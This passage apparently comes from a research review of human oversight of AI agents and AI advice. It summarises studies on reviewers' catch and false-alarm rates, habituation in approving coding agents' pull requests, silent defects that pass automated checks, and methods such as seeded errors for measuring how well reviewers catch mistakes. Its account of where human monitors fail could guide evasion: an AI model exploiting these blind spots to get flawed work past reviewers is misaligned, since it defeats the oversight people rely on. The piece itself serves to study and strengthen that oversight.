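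The two separate assessments increased acceptance of the AI's advice only when they agreed. Yet the AI was right on 75% of listings whether or not the assessments agreed, and both came from the same model. This supports the assumption that people treat overlapping evidence as independent confirmation. It may also be why explanations were associated with larger augmentation in the 2026 meta-analysis. Anything that makes people accept more advice raises their accuracy if the AI is right more often than they are, even if they catch fewer of its errors.

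Teams may do better when people can work with the AI instead of only receiving its verdict. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports gains of 16 to 24 percentage points over people working alone, including on problems that the AI could not solve by itself. In a second dataset, the AI only gave advice, and teams gained nothing when it was wrong. The study also found that people's ability to solve problems alone correlated only moderately with their ability to solve them with an AI, so a model that predicts a reviewer's contribution from their unaided error rate will misjudge some people.

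### People reviewing AI agents

In most of the experiments so far, a person accepts or changes a single answer. Reviewing an agent's work takes longer, and the reviewer often has to decide what to check.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI coding agents on GitHub. The data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in people's first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. The typical time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, perhaps because reviewers had longer backlogs.

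Reviewers becoming more lenient overall does not explain the change, because the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Approval of agents' code also followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents as the explanation.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that reviewers approve by reflex after enough good experiences. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would have kept inspecting as closely as before. In the models of effort, however, a rational reviewer who expects fewer errors looks less hard for them. Code that deserves approval also gives reviewers less to comment on.

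The study supports the assumption that a reviewer's behaviour changes with experience of the AI, but without a measure of code quality, it does not show whether the catch rate fell. The approval rate could have risen from 30% to 37% because reviewers missed more flaws or because fewer submissions were flawed. For example, if reviewers consistently withheld approval from 90% of flawed submissions and 10% of sound ones, the same rise would occur if the share of flawed submissions fell from 75% to about 66%.

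Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured the catch rate in a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic checks exposed, and in two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

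Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, a catch rate of 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so different tasks could have produced a very different average. It rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. People who failed to fix a defect were on average only slightly less confident than those who succeeded, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures.

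The researchers traced where the checking failed:

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more people fixed a defect without following this path. The largest loss came from checks that were too general, such as running the supplied example again. This is hard to reconcile with models in which effort alone determines the catch rate, because nearly everyone made some effort. The last two rows also show a gap between detection and repair, though it is smaller than in the studies of language models correcting themselves.

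Recent experience seemed to affect whether people caught defects. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference fits models in which trust or the criterion responds to recent results. But only six people were in the group with the intervening task, and the catch rate was about the same before any visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). The catch rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results, and a single fixed q would miss that change. Four of the six tasks contained a defect, far more than most reviewers face, so the detection model predicts a lower catch rate at work.

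*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. An AI agent used a web browser to answer questions or complete tasks, and left a record of its steps.

In one study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much an annual family pass to an aquarium would save. The agent's most common error was guessing the child's ticket price, which it did six times. Three people noticed the guess, but none of them reached the right answer. Long records were tiring to read, and some people did not follow up on their doubts.

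Another study compared three kinds of summary of an agent's finished work. People identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The summaries covered different questions, which may explain some of the difference. Many people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

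The last study tested a new display that combined the list with the full record. Each person judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. The reported results imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. They wrongly rejected 2 of 24 correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. They found errors faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they missed an error, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Faster review is therefore not necessarily better, and a model that predicts accuracy from the time or information available to reviewers would have predicted better accuracy with the new display than people achieved.

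### Limits that the models share

The basic account works only if each case has an agreed right answer. In the aquarium task, prices varied by day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. Other participants changed what they wanted after seeing the agent's work. The same output could therefore be an error to one person and acceptable to another, or to the same person later.

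Even when a right answer exists, the answer key may be wrong. If an AI errs on 1% of cases and the key is wrong on another 1%, about half of the AI's apparent errors are correct answers. A reviewer who catches 60% of the AI's real errors and leaves nearly all its correct answers alone will appear to catch only about 30% of errors. This problem grows as AI improves, because a larger share of the apparent errors comes from mistakes in the key.

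The models also start from the AI's output, but much oversight happens earlier. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. Before giving an agent a task, the developers restricted what it could do. They also planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Restrictions and planning can lower the AI error rate, p, so p is partly a result of oversight. An organisation that counts only corrections to finished work may undervalue its reviewers.

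Some of the developers interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, the same shortcut that led laboratory participants to miss silent defects. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so the habit may be more or less common elsewhere. Professionals often know more than laboratory participants and have more to lose. One of the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues reported making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. But professionals also have deadlines and less reason to suspect a planted error. Laboratory results could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well professionals perform.

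A new AI model can change the kinds of error, the reviewer's practice and the reviewer's effort at the same time, but the team models treat each effect separately. Putting the new p into the formula with the old q and f leaves out most of the change.

Averages can also hide rare, severe errors. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors, of which 49 cost $1,000 each and one costs $1 million. A reviewer who catches 90% of the small errors but misses the large one has a catch rate of 88%, but prevents only about 4% of the harm. The cost condition can account for this if the analyst estimates p, q and M separately for severe errors, but the records may contain too few of them to make those estimates.

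Some researchers avoid the shortage of human data by having language models play the reviewer. In the study by Chen and colleagues, five models caught nearly every error but often rejected correct recommendations. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described cut these false alarms by as much as 32 percentage points for one model. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people missed nearly half of the errors but rejected only 2 of 48 correct answers. The tasks and the available evidence were very different, so these results do not show how people and models would compare on the same task. The labelling result does show that a simulated reviewer's error rates can depend on details of the display, and a simulation that includes such a reviewer needs human results to check those rates against. The random sampling of settings in *General Social Agents* would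 suit that check, since it can be used to compare how well a language model and a simple formula predict what people do.

### Measuring q and f

Small errors in the measured rates can reverse a prediction. The table shows the team's error rate when the AI errs on 5% of outputs. Review helps only where the team's rate is below 5%.

| Catch rate, q | f = 1% | f = 2% | f = 3% | f = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
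| 50% | 3.5% | 4.4% | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 4.4% | 5.3% |

The reviewer from the basic account, with a q of 60% and an f of 2%, improves the AI's output. If the true values are 50% and 3%, the same reviewer makes the output worse. Because correct outputs are 19 times as common as errors here, one percentage point of f matters as much as 19 points of q. Tests that only count how many errors a reviewer finds therefore don't measure f, which has to be estimated more precisely than q.

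The last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows how much a few responses can change the prediction from a small test. If the AI errs 5% of the time, and each rejected answer is replaced with a correct one if it was wrong and a wrong one if it was correct, the rates for the old display predict a team error of about 10%. The rates for the new display predict about 2.3%, and the whole difference comes from two rejections of correct answers.

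Measuring f precisely enough to tell whether review helps takes a large sample. If a reviewer spoils 2 of 100 correct outputs, the 95% interval for f runs from about 0.2% to 7%. With a q of 60%, review stops helping at an f of 3.2%. Even if q were known exactly, it would take about 900 correct outputs for the interval around a measured f of 2% to stay below 3.2%.

An organisation can collect most of the data it needs by mixing outputs with known answers into normal work. Some should contain seeded errors, to measure q, and many more should be correct, to measure f. An error counts as caught only if the final version is right. The reviewer should have the usual time limits and screen. If the test has a higher proportion of errors than normal work, the results need the conversion through d' described earlier, which assumes that the reviewer adjusts as the detection model predicts.

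In unaided trials, people answer a random sample of cases before they see the AI's output. These trials measure how accurate people are without help and how often they go wrong on the same cases as the AI, neither of which seeded errors can measure. If people then see the AI's answer and decide again, the change in their answers shows how much they rely on it. Committing to an answer can make people more reluctant to change their minds, so some cases should follow the normal procedure for comparison.

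Seeded errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on errors seeded independently of the AI. A ratio of 1 suggests that the reviewer and the AI fail independently. If a reviewer misses 20% of seeded errors but 40% of the AI's own, the ratio is 2, and a forecast based on seeded errors would set q at 80% when it is really 60%. Each kind of error needs its own ratio, since a reviewer may share the AI's blind spots about one kind but not another.

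Ghanem treats a reviewer who never overrides an imperfect AI as someone who is not really reviewing. Never overriding is a reasonable warning sign over a long enough period, but it can be misleading over a short one. Suppose the AI errs 5% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A diligent reviewer with a d' of 1.5 should then override fewer than 1% of outputs, and has about a 40% chance of overriding none in 100. Seeded errors are a fairer test because they show what the reviewer does when an override is needed.

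Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio again whenever the AI model, its supplier or its fine-tuning changes. The same applies to q and f. Where it is safe, an organisation can also randomly assign a small share of cases to the AI alone and another to people alone, and handle the rest as usual. Comparing the three groups measures augmentation and complementarity without assuming that any of the team models is right.
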